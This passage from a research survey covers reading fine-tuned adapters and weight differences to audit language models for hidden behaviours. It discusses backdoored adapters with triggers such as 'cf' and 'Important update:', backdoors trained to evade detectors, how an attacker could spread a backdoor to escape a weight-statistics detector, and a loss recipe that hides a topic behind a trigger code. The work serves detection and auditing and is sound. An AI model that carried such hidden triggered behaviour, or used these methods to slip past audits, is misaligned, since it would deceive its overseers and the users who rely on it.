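With g = −1, however, u and v can both change sign. The two minus signs cancel in the product, so the decomposition is equally valid. Each component can change sign independently, so a rank-8 matrix has 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns. W2T removes this ambiguity with a fixed convention. Such a convention could, for instance, require the entry of each u with the largest absolute value to be positive. Any rule of this kind is sensitive to small weight changes in some cases. If the two largest entries of u are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, a tiny change in the weights can change which is larger, and so reverse the signs of both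 u and v.

Repeated singular values are harder to deal with. Consider the update [1, 0; 0, 1], whose two singular values are both 1. Its components can point along the two axes, the two diagonals, or any other perpendicular pair, and still sum to the same matrix. Fixing the signs doesn't determine which pair to use. Han and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and rely on the decomposition routine being deterministic to get a consistent answer. Exact ties should be rare in trained adapters, but when two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions a long way.

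Next, W2T converts each component into a token, a short list of numbers that a Transformer can process. Separate learned layers compress u and v, another layer combines them, and σ controls the strength of the result. A small Transformer compares the tokens from each weight matrix and averages them, counting stronger components more heavily. A second Transformer compares these averages across the model, each labelled with its layer and matrix type, and combines them into one embedding for the adapter.

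To test the canonical form, Han and colleagues rewrote adapters with random choices of G, thirty for each strength of rewriting. The embeddings barely changed and the predictions stayed the same. When they fed in raw factors instead, the embeddings and predictions both changed sharply, and accuracy on faces fell close to that of readers with no canonical form.

### What the W2T embeddings predict

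Han and colleagues built larger collections of adapters than Putterman and colleagues had. They gave every adapter rank 8 and set aside a tenth of each collection for testing. The image adapters cover 10,177 celebrities, with 40 facial attributes, and 11,788 bird photographs, with 312 attributes. For language, they trained 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each on a single short text that people had labelled with one or more of 28 emotion categories. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the reader ranks an adapter with an attribute above one without it, and would be 50% for random guessing.

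| Reader | Emotions in text | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three readers of raw factors | 51.78% | 60.66% | 50.41% |
| GL-net | 47.77% | 89.53% | 69.84% |
| W2T | 61.25% | 89.64% | 73.72% |

The two designs that handle the ambiguity perform almost equally well on faces. The emotion task is the only test here of what a language adapter learned from its text, and the result is weak. W2T beats the alternatives, but its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, averages 5.67% across emotions. Training on one short text may change the weights too little to reveal the text's emotions. It is also an unusual kind of fine-tuning, so the score may be a poor guide to results on adapters that implant a strong and consistent behaviour.

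Performance is again much easier to predict. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with varying settings. W2T predicted the accuracy of the test adapters with a mean error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for GL-net. The test adapters had the same task and range of settings as the training adapters.

Only the retrieval test used new tasks. The researchers froze the reader they had trained on ARC-Easy scores and gave it 600 query adapters, each trained on 1 to 256 examples from one of four other tasks. For each query, they used the reader's embeddings to search 1,296 other adapters for ones trained on the same task. They scored the top ten results with NDCG, which gives more weight to higher-ranked results and is 100% if all ten are relevant. A random ordering would score about 25%, since each task accounts for about a quarter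 of the pool.

W2T averaged 65.71%, compared with 43.97% for GL-net and 35.73% for a plain comparison of raw factors. Its scores varied widely by task. W2T scored 99.14% on ARC-Challenge, which is hardly a new task because its questions are the harder ones from the same source as ARC-Easy. It scored 87.96% on programming problems, 50.76% on yes-or-no reading questions, and 24.97% on school mathematics, which is no better than a random ordering. In learning to predict exam scores, the embedding apparently captured only some of the differences between tasks.

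Han and colleagues also trained W2T on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5. The average F1 score was 48.06%, close to the 50.24% of a reader trained on version 1.5 adapters. GL-net transferred almost equally well. An embedding can therefore remain useful when the base model changes to a closely related one, though this is a much smaller change than moving from Llama to Qwen.

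### Larger collections of image adapters

The largest of these studies use image models, where adapters take little compute to train and their effects are easy to see. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced weights2weights, a collection of about 65,000 rank-1 adapters, each trained to make Stable Diffusion generate one synthetic person's face. Each adapter is a list of roughly 100,000 numbers. The researchers reduced each list to 1,000 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the adapters vary most, and fitted a linear classifier to each facial attribute.

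A classifier of this kind defines a direction in weight space. If θ is an adapter and n is the direction for beards, then θ + αn is a new adapter, and the person it generates has more of a beard as α grows. This effect is better evidence that the direction represents beards than the classifier's accuracy alone, because a classifier can be accurate by detecting a trait that merely accompanies beards. The directions can still mix correlated traits. For example, the directions for "young" and "bald" overlapped, but the overlap shrank as the number of adapters grew.

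Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, used 8,192 of the same adapters to test whether a learned embedding improves on the raw weights. They trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes each adapter into a compact form and then reconstructs it, without any attribute labels. The embedding added little for editing, since a direction for baldness worked about equally well on embeddings and on raw weights. But embeddings tolerated noise better. With noise at three quarters of the natural spread, most of the raw weights produced texture instead of a face, while the embeddings still produced recognisable people. This may be partly because the decoder had only learned to output face adapters. A second autoencoder handled rank-1 and rank-2 adapters together, but the reconstructed faces were of lower quality.

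Grävinghoff and colleagues also report that the full weights2weights collection contains only 9,256 distinct people, typically with six adapters each. They split their sample by adapter rather than by person, so some test adapters were near-copies of training adapters. They point out that this inflates their held-out scores.

In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) trained 100,000 rank-1 adapters on more varied subjects, covering 264 narrow categories, such as dog breeds, grouped into ten general classes. They ran classifiers on subsets of up to 50,000 adapters to predict the general class. With flattened raw factors as input, accuracy rose from 15.6% with 1,000 adapters to 65.8% with 10,000 and 93.3% with 50,000. At rank 1, the only ambiguity in the factors is one number g per matrix, which may be why raw factors worked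 once there was enough data. All ten classes appeared in both the training and test sets.

The classifier may have reached 93.3% by detecting the class word in the training prompts rather than what was in the pictures. Every prompt named the general class, as in "a photo of sks dog", and the most informative layers were those that process the prompt. One such layer alone gave 97.0%. Oddly, five summary statistics of a whole adapter, such as its mean and largest weight, reached 93.2%, while 896 statistics taken matrix by matrix reached only 63.7%.

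Duszenko and Bielak also tested a safety application, separating adapters trained on sexually explicit drawings from adapters trained on neutral photographs with 98.1% accuracy. The test used only 160 adapters, 32 of them for evaluation, and they chose the best layer during evaluation, which tends to inflate the score.

### Screening for backdoors

A backdoored language adapter is closer to the hidden behaviours that interest auditors. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a very small detector for them. It looks at four attention matrices in one layer and computes five statistics of the update to each:

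- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update
- the share of the singular values' total that belongs to the largest
- their entropy, which is high if the strength is spread evenly
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high if a few are extreme

Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then labels the adapter benign or poisoned. The idea is that a backdoor links one trigger to one response, so it should concentrate the update in a few directions.

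For each of three model families, the researchers fitted the detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. It made no mistakes in any family. The poisoned adapters responded to either a rare token, "cf", or the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples contained the trigger.

However, the test data closely resembled the training data. Both triggers had appeared in training, and the benign test adapters came from different random samples of four of the eight datasets used there. The adapters also appear to change only the one layer that the detector examines, whereas people who share adapters usually train many layers. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. On a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, that could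 mean thousands of false alarms.

The statistics also depend on the rank. A rank-1 update has only one nonzero singular value, so the largest value's share is always 1 and the entropy is always 0. Two of the five statistics would therefore be useless on the basketball model of Goel and colleagues, and two others would be identical to each other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did know could try to spread the backdoor over more directions, and they leave robustness to this as an open problem.

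The detector doesn't indicate what the backdoor does, but a side experiment gave a limited clue. For one matrix of the Llama model, the researchers looked up which vocabulary items the strongest output direction most favoured. Knowing the backdoor's response in advance, they checked the rank of a token from it, "HACKED". In adapters with 5% poisoned examples, the token ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% poisoning it was almost never in the top twenty.

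### Writing adapters from text

Much of the work that connects adapters with language runs in the other direction. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a hypernetwork that takes a description of a task and writes an adapter for it. In the notation of *PRISP* (2026), which builds on the method, a description t gives

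H(t) = {(A₁, B₁), …, (A_L, B_L)}

with one pair of factors for each of the L matrices to change. Training H takes many examples, but afterwards a new description needs only one pass through H and no fine-tuning. According to *vSFT* (2026), later hypernetworks write adapters from documents, code repositories and descriptions of skills, and *vSFT* itself uses one to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments.

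If a hypernetwork can produce a working adapter from a description it never saw in training, then descriptions and weights must be related in some regular way that a network can learn. This is mildly encouraging for reading behaviours from weights, but writing weights from descriptions is easier in an important respect. Many different updates can make a model good at the same task, even after removing the ambiguity of G. A hypernetwork only has to produce one of them, while a reader has to recognise whichever one an unknown developer's training reached.

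The description t may also leave out some of what the adapter does. Someone who uses Text-to-LoRA supplies t and checks whether the adapter does what t describes, but that check won't reveal additional behaviours, which are what an auditor is looking for. A hypernetwork could still help by producing labelled adapters with little compute for a reader to train on, though the reader might then learn patterns specific to the hypernetwork's adapters and fail on those from ordinary fine-tuning.

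### Labels chosen in advance

Turning an embedding into a statement about the adapter requires a classifier, which can only choose among labels that its designer listed and had examples of. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* acknowledges that its directions are limited to the attributes labelled in the CelebA dataset. CelebA has a label for wearing a hat, but Grävinghoff and colleagues could not fit a direction for it because they found that none of the 64,974 adapters had that label. For a smaller set of dog breeds, weights2weights used labels written by GPT-4. This makes a list easier to produce, but the list is still needed before the classifier can be trained.

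*AutoLoRA* (2025) loosens the restriction for image adapters. It trains an encoder to place adapter weights near matching text in a shared embedding space. Users can then search a collection of adapters with their own phrases, including ones no designer listed. This is enough for finding an illustration style, because the user knows what they want. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have to try one phrase after another, and the scores would rank only the phrases tried.

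A classifier trained on backdoored adapters might flag Goel and colleagues' basketball model. To identify the hidden topic as the NBA, though, it would need "NBA" among its labels and adapters about the NBA among its training examples. The language-model readers in *LoRAcles* would not need these, since they compose their answers in words.

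## Language models that take adapter weights as input

To train a language model to read weights, researchers need a way to put the weights into it, as well as thousands of adapters paired with questions and correct answers. *LoRAcles*, which De Schamphelaere, Bauer, Nanda and Ong presented at a workshop in 2026, offers a way to meet both needs.

### Weights as tokens

A language model splits its input text into tokens and converts each token to a vector, whose length is the model's width (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). All the later layers operate on vectors, so the model can also take vectors that don't come from text. Activation oracles, an earlier kind of interpretability tool, take an activation from another model as if it were a token and answer questions about it.

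Weights are harder to fit into a language model's context window because there are so many of them. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* uses the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and can process 131,072 tokens at once. With one weight per token, only 0.0016% of the weights would fit. Packing 4,096 weights into each token would raise that to 6.71%.

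An adapter is much smaller, and its components contain vectors that a reader built on the same base model can take as input unchanged. Most weight matrices in a transformer either read from the residual stream or write to it. A component's input direction v has the model's width if the matrix reads from the stream, and its output direction u does if the matrix writes to it.

The vectors also carry recognisable content before any model is trained to read them. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) studied adapters made from skill documents, which are written instructions for a class of tasks. They subtracted what the adapters had in common and found the vocabulary items that best matched the remaining output directions. Of the top 40 words for an adapter, 73% occurred in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. A language model that receives such directions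 might learn what they mean, because its own layers already use the same space.

### How one reader encodes an adapter

The model card of the *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B describes the full method. The base model has 48 layers and a width of 2,048. In each layer, the encoding covers five matrices that read from the residual stream (query, key, value, and the feed-forward "gate" and "up" matrices) and two that write to it (the attention output and feed-forward "down" matrices). It keeps the 16 strongest directions of each matrix, which gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 tokens.

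For a reading matrix with update ΔW = BA, the program computes

Aᵀ(BᵀB)A = ΔWᵀΔW

The eigenvectors of ΔWᵀΔW are the input directions v, and its eigenvalues are the squared strengths σ². Each token is the vector σv. For a writing matrix, the program instead uses ΔWΔWᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the output directions u.

In the earlier rank-1 example, B = [1; 2] and A = [3, 4], so BᵀB = 5 and AᵀBᵀBA = [45, 60; 60, 80]. The only nonzero eigenvalue of this matrix is 125, so σ is √125, about 11.2, and v is (0.6, 0.8), as before. The token is about (6.7, 8.9). Every equivalent pair of factors gives the same token, just as every equivalent pair gives the same canonical form in the method of Han and colleagues.

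In Qwen3-Coder-30B, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of 128 separate networks, called experts, of which eight process any given token. The program sums the matrices ΔWᵀΔW over the experts, because the updates ΔW could cancel if they were averaged first. If one expert's update is [3, 4; 6, 8] and another's is the negative of this, the average is zero, but the sum of their ΔWᵀΔW matrices is [90, 120; 120, 160]. According to the card, averaging first weakens the signal about a hundredfold.

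The encoding drops u from each component of a reading matrix and v from each component of a writing matrix. It also drops the sign. ΔW and −ΔW have the same squared form, so an adapter and its exact opposite produce identical tokens. If one made a model flatter its users more and the other made it flatter them less, no reader could tell them apart from these tokens. Fine-tuning rarely produces exact opposites, and a reader can often guess which of the two is more likely, but the missing sign is still a reason to be careful with descriptions that depend on whether a tendency increased or decreased.

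The prompt opens with a sentence announcing that a weight update follows. Then come 16 groups of 336 question marks, each under a heading that gives its place in the order of strength. The question marks are placeholders. At the output of the model's second layer, the program replaces the vector h at each placeholder by

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is the token's direction, scaled to length 1. If h = (0, 2) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then h′ = (1.2, 3.6). The added vector is always as long as the one already there, so neither swamps the other. The remaining layers process the result together with an ordinary question, such as a request to describe what the weights contain, and the model writes its answer. Scaling v̂ to length 1 throws away σ, so the reader receives the order of the directions within each matrix but not how strong they are.

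The reader's developers froze the base model and added a rank-256 adapter, with about 214 million trainable weights, to the attention matrices. They trained the reader for one pass over about 13,400 rank-16 adapters, each paired with a question and a reference answer, to make the reference answer more probable. On 181 held-out adapters, the reader predicted the reference answers much better when given the tokens for the matching adapter than when given those for a different one.

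### Documents in place of labelled behaviours

The iter.ca notes contain no good answer to the problem of training data, because nobody has a stock of fully interpreted models to learn from. They include a suggestion to train small models to follow randomly generated flow charts, so that each chart could serve as a label. Goel and colleagues made their labels by inventing topics and fine-tuning a model on each.

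De Schamphelaere and colleagues took small sets of documents from the kind of web text used in pretraining, trained a LoRA adapter on each set, and trained the reader to answer questions about the documents. They call this self-supervised because the labels come from the text itself. A language model can write the questions and answers from the documents, so nobody has to think up a behaviour, write examples of it and check that the adapter learned it.

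The released *LoRAcles* training data covers about 27,600 adapters, with another 350 held out. Each adapter was trained on 1 to 22 documents, in one to three passes and at a random learning rate, so the updates differ in strength as well as content. The documents include medical advice, celebrity gossip and weather bulletins. The eight question types range from a request for the topic in a short phrase to a request for extreme detail. One adapter was trained on a single page of advice on asthma, and the reference answer mentions inhaler technique and mopping floors instead of sweeping them. Another was trained on two documents on unrelated subjects, so its answer has to list both fish-tank cleaning and cloud computing.

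These reference answers describe the documents, and an adapter may not have stored everything in them. For example, one answer gives the maximum depth of a marine cave in the Bahamas as 67 metres. A short fine-tuning run may not have stored that number in the weights, or not in a form that the encoding preserves. If so, the training rewards the reader for producing a detail that it cannot recover from its input. This could be one source of the hallucinations that De Schamphelaere and colleagues list among the method's limits, though its contribution is hard to estimate. It would also fit the behaviour of the Qwen3-Coder reader, which reliably recovers the subject of the documents but sometimes attaches the wrong name to the right event.

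### From the content of documents to behaviour

Auditors mostly want to know how a model behaves, but the training questions are mostly about what documents contain. Learning about asthma gives a model more knowledge of one subject, while learning to flatter may change its responses on every subject, even if it never saw a document about flattery. A document-trained reader can report the flattery only if the update contains directions that resemble those from documents about flattery, or if the reader has learned a more general skill, such as naming the concept a direction represents.

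There is some reason to expect an overlap, because documents alone can change how a model behaves. In *spillover-3d_printing_harmful*, cds-jb published a Qwen3-14B adapter trained only on 48 synthetic documents that all assert a target behaviour, along with measurements of how far that behaviour spread. The better evidence is that LoRAcles have the highest published scores on AuditBench, whose models have hidden behaviours such as secret loyalties.

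Other results suggest that the transfer is incomplete. The Hugging Face account ceselder publishes models from the LoRAcles project, including a document-trained reader that was trained further on adapters for over a thousand instruction-following tasks. *LoL LoRAcle v1* reports that the reader's loss on held-out questions fell from 4.09 before this extra training to 1.32 after one pass through 4,520 questions. (A lower loss means that the reader assigns the reference answer a higher probability.) A reader that could already describe tasks from adapter weights should have started with a lower loss. However, part of the fall must come from learning how the new answers were worded, and the loss can't separate this from learning to describe the tasks.

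### More adapters, and better training

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained readers for the base models Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. They report that performance improved smoothly as the training set grew to 100,000 adapters, about twenty times as many as Goel and colleagues had. They add that the method may need refinement to scale further.

Smaller experiments from the project gave less consistent results. The model card of *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* compares five Qwen3-14B readers trained on 2,500 to 25,000 adapters. The share of correct answers, averaged over four test sets, was 12.4% with 2,500 adapters, 11.4% with 5,000 and 13.6% with 25,000. On 27 out-of-distribution models, it rose with each increase in adapters, from 10.5% to 16.8%. On 20 models with hidden triggers, it fell from 15.0% to 6.2%, although results from so few models are noisy. The larger runs also trained for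 more steps, so the gains may not all come from the variety of adapters. Overall, a tenfold increase in data helped little in these experiments, and the smooth curve up to 100,000 adapters presumably depends on later improvements to the training recipe.

Changing the training objective may be one such improvement. A separate experiment trained the reader on adapters that give a model a persona. With ordinary supervised training, which teaches the reader to reproduce reference answers, it scored about 55% on AuditBench with anywhere from 500 to 11,000 personas. *LoRAcle KL-distill N5k* reports that with distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's probabilities, the score rose from 67.0% with 1,000 personas to 72.8% with 11,000. These figures count a model as solved if at least one of several answers is right, so they aren't comparable with the averages above.

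The project also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the reader for good answers it generates. For *blessed_run_2*, ceselder (2026) kept an intermediate version of one such run because a few more rounds cut its score on triggers from 60% to 35%. The released reader for the larger base model, loracles-interpretability's *loracle-llama-3.3-70B-no-rl*, was trained without reinforcement learning.

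A reader may also ignore its input. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, by ceselder, describes training a reader on 25,000 adapters with ranks between 1 and 32. In the first version, the constant that multiplies BA was inversely proportional to the rank, and the reader predicted answers equally well whether it received the right adapter's tokens or another's. Making the constant inversely proportional to the square root of the rank solved the problem. The card attributes the failure to tokens that varied 32-fold in size, which is a little odd because the encoder normalises the tokens before the model processes them. Another possibility is that the constant changed how much each adapter learned during its own training.

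In the same card, the number of directions per matrix also made a large difference. On AuditBench, the reader found 8.9% of the behaviours with one direction per matrix and 35.7% with 32. The score rose further with 48 but dropped with 64, both more than the reader was given in training. Information about the behaviours is evidently spread well beyond the strongest direction of each update.

### Subliminal learning

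De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles can detect subtle changes such as those from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers acquires the same trait, even though reading them would not reveal it.

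This tests whether a document-trained reader can detect something in the weights that a summary of the documents would leave out. The reader was trained only to report what the documents were about, which in this case is numbers, so it would have to detect something else in the weights to mention owls.

The trait can be easy to find by asking the model about it. According to Featherless' *qwen3 14b owl subliminal fullft*, a Qwen3-14B student trained on 933,836 filtered number sequences named the owl as its favourite animal 57.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the base model. Anyone who asked about animals would notice this preference, but a weight reader has the advantage that nobody needs to think of the question first.

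Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears under full-parameter fine-tuning. If that were right, a reader's success on these models would be weak evidence about other fine-tuning methods. But *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports the effect at every LoRA rank and under full-parameter fine-tuning, given a tuned learning rate and enough data. The owl student is also a full-parameter fine-tune. So the claim that the effect disappears looks too strong, although the amount of data that full-parameter fine-tuning can require suggests that LoRA makes the effect easier to produce.

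### Full-parameter fine-tunes

A meta-model that takes LoRA adapters as input can also take a full-parameter weight difference. The user subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, splits each resulting matrix into components, and keeps only the strongest (16 per matrix in the recipe for Qwen3-Coder-30B). These components are then encoded in the same way as a LoRA update.

Keeping only the top 16 directions gives the best rank-16 approximation of the full difference, but it may still be a poor one if the change is spread across many directions. If the change were equally strong in all 2,048 input directions, the top 16 would hold 0.8% of its total squared size. Real fine-tuning is more concentrated than that. Even so, the result differs from the LoRA updates that the reader was trained on, because full-parameter fine-tuning rarely creates the strong new directions that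 LoRA does, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found.

*LoRAcles* claims only that the readers can describe "some learned behaviors" from full-parameter weights. To compare the two fine-tuning methods, the project trained matching pairs of models. cds-jb released one of the full-parameter versions, *qwen3-14b-cloud-taboo-fullft*, a "taboo" model built around the word "cloud". The owl student is part of the same comparison. Each of these models has one narrow trait. This suits the readers, since De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that LoRAcles currently bring out only the most salient changes. A full-parameter fine-tune that altered dozens of habits at once would be much harder to describe.

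### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) asked the more basic question of whether a language model can learn to compute with weights at all. Their reader, built on Qwen 2.5 3B, takes the raw weights of a complete small network, with no base model to subtract. Each network is a one-layer transformer with a width of 8 and about 2,000 weights, excluding its embeddings, and it sorts sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The rows of its weight matrices contain only 8 or 16 numbers, so a learned linear layer maps each row to the reader's width of 2,048 so that it can serve as a token. A label added to each token marks which matrix the row came from.

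Training followed a four-stage curriculum. In the first stage, the reader received a random 10 × 8 matrix W and a vector h and had to find the largest entry of Wh. With the smaller matrix W = [1, 2; 3, −1] and h = (1, 1), for example, Wh is (3, 2), so the answer is the first entry. In the second stage, the reader had to output all of Wh. The third stage used the projections inside attention, and the fourth used real trained transformers, with a new one at every step so that memorising them would not help.

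The reader's accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing, for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92% around step 2,200. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking, and a common explanation is that a general procedure forms slowly alongside a shallow one and eventually takes over. Accuracy never jumped when Kabra and colleagues removed the labels that identify the matrices, or when they cut the learning rate to a third.

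The reader then failed at the next, harder task, predicting the output of a feed-forward block. The block computes h + W₂·GELU(W₁h), where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the reader's accuracy stopped at 45%. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier given h but no weights reaches 45.1%. The reader had apparently learned to copy the part of the answer already in its input and ignore the matrices.

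They got around this by running the language model five times for each pass through the small transformer, once per matrix multiplication, and using ordinary code for the rest, including the nonlinear steps. Accuracy reached 99.0% on networks that were not in the language model's training data. The result shows that a language model can learn to multiply a vector by injected weights accurately, but the code supplies the structure of the computation.

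In the second phase, the reader chooses among short fixed answers to diagnostic questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or how large certain attention weights are. It trained on about 4,400 networks with deliberate defects but no backdoors. Kabra and colleagues then combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score and tested whether the score separated clean networks from backdoored ones. For comparison, they also built a measure of the attention weights, which the table lists as the statistical detector. The table's figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

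| Backdoor | Statistical detector | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger token in first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to evade detectors | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger token in last position | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Much weaker version | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The oracle scored 0.81 on the full mixture. In a separate test with only the first kind of backdoor, it scored 0.93, detecting 94% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagging 20% of the clean ones. Its advantage over the statistical detector is that its performance doesn't drop sharply when the attack changes.

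The oracle was not trained on the test backdoors, but one of the deliberate defects in its training data was very similar to them. That defect came from training a network to answer with a particular class whenever a particular token appeared. Kabra and colleagues call it the closest benign proxy to a backdoor, and it is hard to see much difference between the two.

Starting the second phase from the reader that had learned to simulate networks reduced the overall score from 0.81 to 0.73. Simulation training improved results on the first kind of backdoor but made them much worse on the weak one. Being able to multiply by weights seems to help little with questions about the weights' statistics, many of which a short program could answer exactly.

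These small transformers are very different from the adapters of large models. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,300 times as many numbers as one of these transformers, and the Qwen3-Coder reader's 5,376 input tokens contain about 11 million numbers. Kabra and colleagues expect injecting raw weights to become impractical beyond a few million weights. Their networks also learned random assignments of tokens to classes, so a reader had no subject or habit to describe.

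### Reading compared with running

Swadha and colleagues tried a weight reader with a different design on large-model adapters, and it failed almost completely. They used an existing hypernetwork to turn each of about 11,000 skill documents into a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B. A learned encoder compressed each adapter into a short series of vectors, and a language model had to write the document from them. To measure how much the language model used the adapter, they compared the probability it gave the correct document with the right adapter and with a wrong one. The right adapter added about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens of document, while identifying one skill out of 11,000 takes 13.4 bits.

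The text-generating model failed to learn a general translation from weights to text, although the weights contained the information it needed. A separate network that matched adapters to documents picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. The text-generating model could also make full use of the adapters when it was trained on only eight of them.

The design differed from LoRAcles in ways that probably matter. It compressed the adapter heavily, whereas LoRAcles pass thousands of directions to the model in the model's own vector space. The hypernetwork's adapters were also unusually alike, with only 11.6% of their squared size specific to the skill. Writing out a whole document is also harder than answering a question about it. The result is therefore weak evidence against LoRAcles, but it shows that a powerful language model and thousands of examples are not enough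 without a suitable encoding.

Swadha and colleagues ran each skill's adapter together with a self-describing adapter, which they trained across thousands of skills to make the model write out its own document. This recovered 39–44% of the key instructions, compared with 22% for the best method that used only weights.

The method worked only when the document's content had directly shaped the adapter. Other adapters were trained to make a model answer requests as if it had the document, without ever being given the document's text. These adapters gave the model about half the benefit of the original document, but the same adapter-reading models recovered only 1–2% of the instructions from them. Those models had been trained on stored text, and their training largely failed to carry over to adapters that encoded behaviour instead.

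## Training a fine-tuned model to describe its own weight difference

Diff Interpretation Tuning predates the work of Swadha and colleagues and uses a self-describing adapter in a simpler way. Goel (2025) called it "diff interpretation training" in an MIT thesis, *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs*, and tried it on two simple tasks. Goel and colleagues released a fuller version that October and published it at the ICLR 2026 conference. An adapter trained on models for one task describes new models of that kind very well, but it fails almost completely on models trained for the other task.

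### From a label to a trained adapter

The procedure starts from a label, such as "Harry Potter", which is the answer to the fixed question "What topic have you been trained on?"

The first step is to generate training data that matches the label. Goel and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 270 open-ended questions on subjects such as economics, food and personal development, and told it to answer as a Harry Potter fan.

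The second step is to fine-tune the base model M on these answers, which gives a model Mᵢ with a known topic. To hide the topic behind a trigger, the researchers trained on three versions of each question: one with the right "SEP code" in front, one with a wrong code, and one with no code. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, combines the three:

loss = (L_right + L_wrong + 5 L_none) / 7

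L_right is low when the model gives the Harry Potter answer. L_wrong and L_none are KL divergences that measure how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the base model M. The model therefore learns to talk about Harry Potter after the right code and to behave like M otherwise.

The last step is to attach one shared adapter A to each Mᵢ in turn and train A, with everything else frozen, to make the model answer the question with its label. If q is the question and the label yᵢ consists of tokens yᵢ,₁, yᵢ,₂ and so on, the loss over n models is

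L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ(A), where Lᵢ(A) = −Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | q, earlier tokens of yᵢ)

and P is the probability that Mᵢ gives with A attached. For the Harry Potter model, suppose that "Harry" and "Potter" are one token each. The question contains no trigger, so at first the model behaves like an ordinary assistant and might begin its answer with "Harry" with probability 0.001. Given "Harry", it might continue with "Potter" with probability 0.9. The loss is then −ln 0.001 − ln 0.9, or about 7.0. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.23.

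The 4,660 training models each have their own topic. An adapter that ignored the weight difference could do no better than give every topic a probability of 1/4,660, for an average loss of ln 4,660, or about 8.4. An adapter could get a lower loss by memorising which label goes with each training difference, so it needs to be tested on held-out models.

Making thousands of models is cheap at this scale. A topic model based on Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to train on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, at a rental cost of about 2.4 cents. All 4,760 would cost about $112, not counting the cost of generating the training text. Training several LoRA adapters at once on a single copy of the frozen base model helps keep the cost down. The researchers trained more than 40,000 weight differences in total.

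### Reporting hidden topics

The researchers drew the topics for their 4,760 rank-1 weight differences at random from a list of 7,930 that they made with help from ChatGPT and GPT-4o mini. The self-describing adapter has rank 16. The 100 held-out topics include the Roman Senate, Lady Gaga and the NBA.

The judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, scored each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. A 5 means the two are nearly identical, and a 1 is the default for topics with little in common. For example, "Artistic Expression" scored 4 as a guess for "Art Exhibitions", "Looping" scored 2 for "The Möbius Strip", and "The Great Wall of China" scored 1 for "Vietnamese War". The judge had instructions to choose the lower score when uncertain.

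The table gives the average scores for five base models. In the four columns for ordinary questioning, o4-mini also made the guesses, based on the fine-tuned model's replies.

| Base model | Direct question | 20 questions | Direct question with trigger | 20 questions with trigger | Self-describing adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.79 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 3.28 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
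| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 3.12 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 3.40 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.09 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On Qwen3-4B, 87 of the 100 answers scored 5 and none scored 1. The adapter never receives the trigger, but on the three larger models it does about as well as a questioner who knows the trigger. It is less successful at getting the two smallest models to name their topics, although the topics are clearly present, since twenty questions with the trigger reveal them. With Gemma3-1B, 16 of the 100 answers scored 1.

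The twenty-question column may overstate how well ordinary testing works, because the test questions came from the same pool of 450 as the training questions, although in different styles. An agent built on GPT-5.1 that wrote its own questions did worse, even though it could send each one to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. It was limited to 20 messages, and raising the limit to 100 on Qwen3-4B helped very little. Goel and colleagues suspect that the hidden behaviour is harder to trigger by accident when a question is less like those in training. The agent did well once it had the trigger, so its main problem was not knowing what the trigger was.

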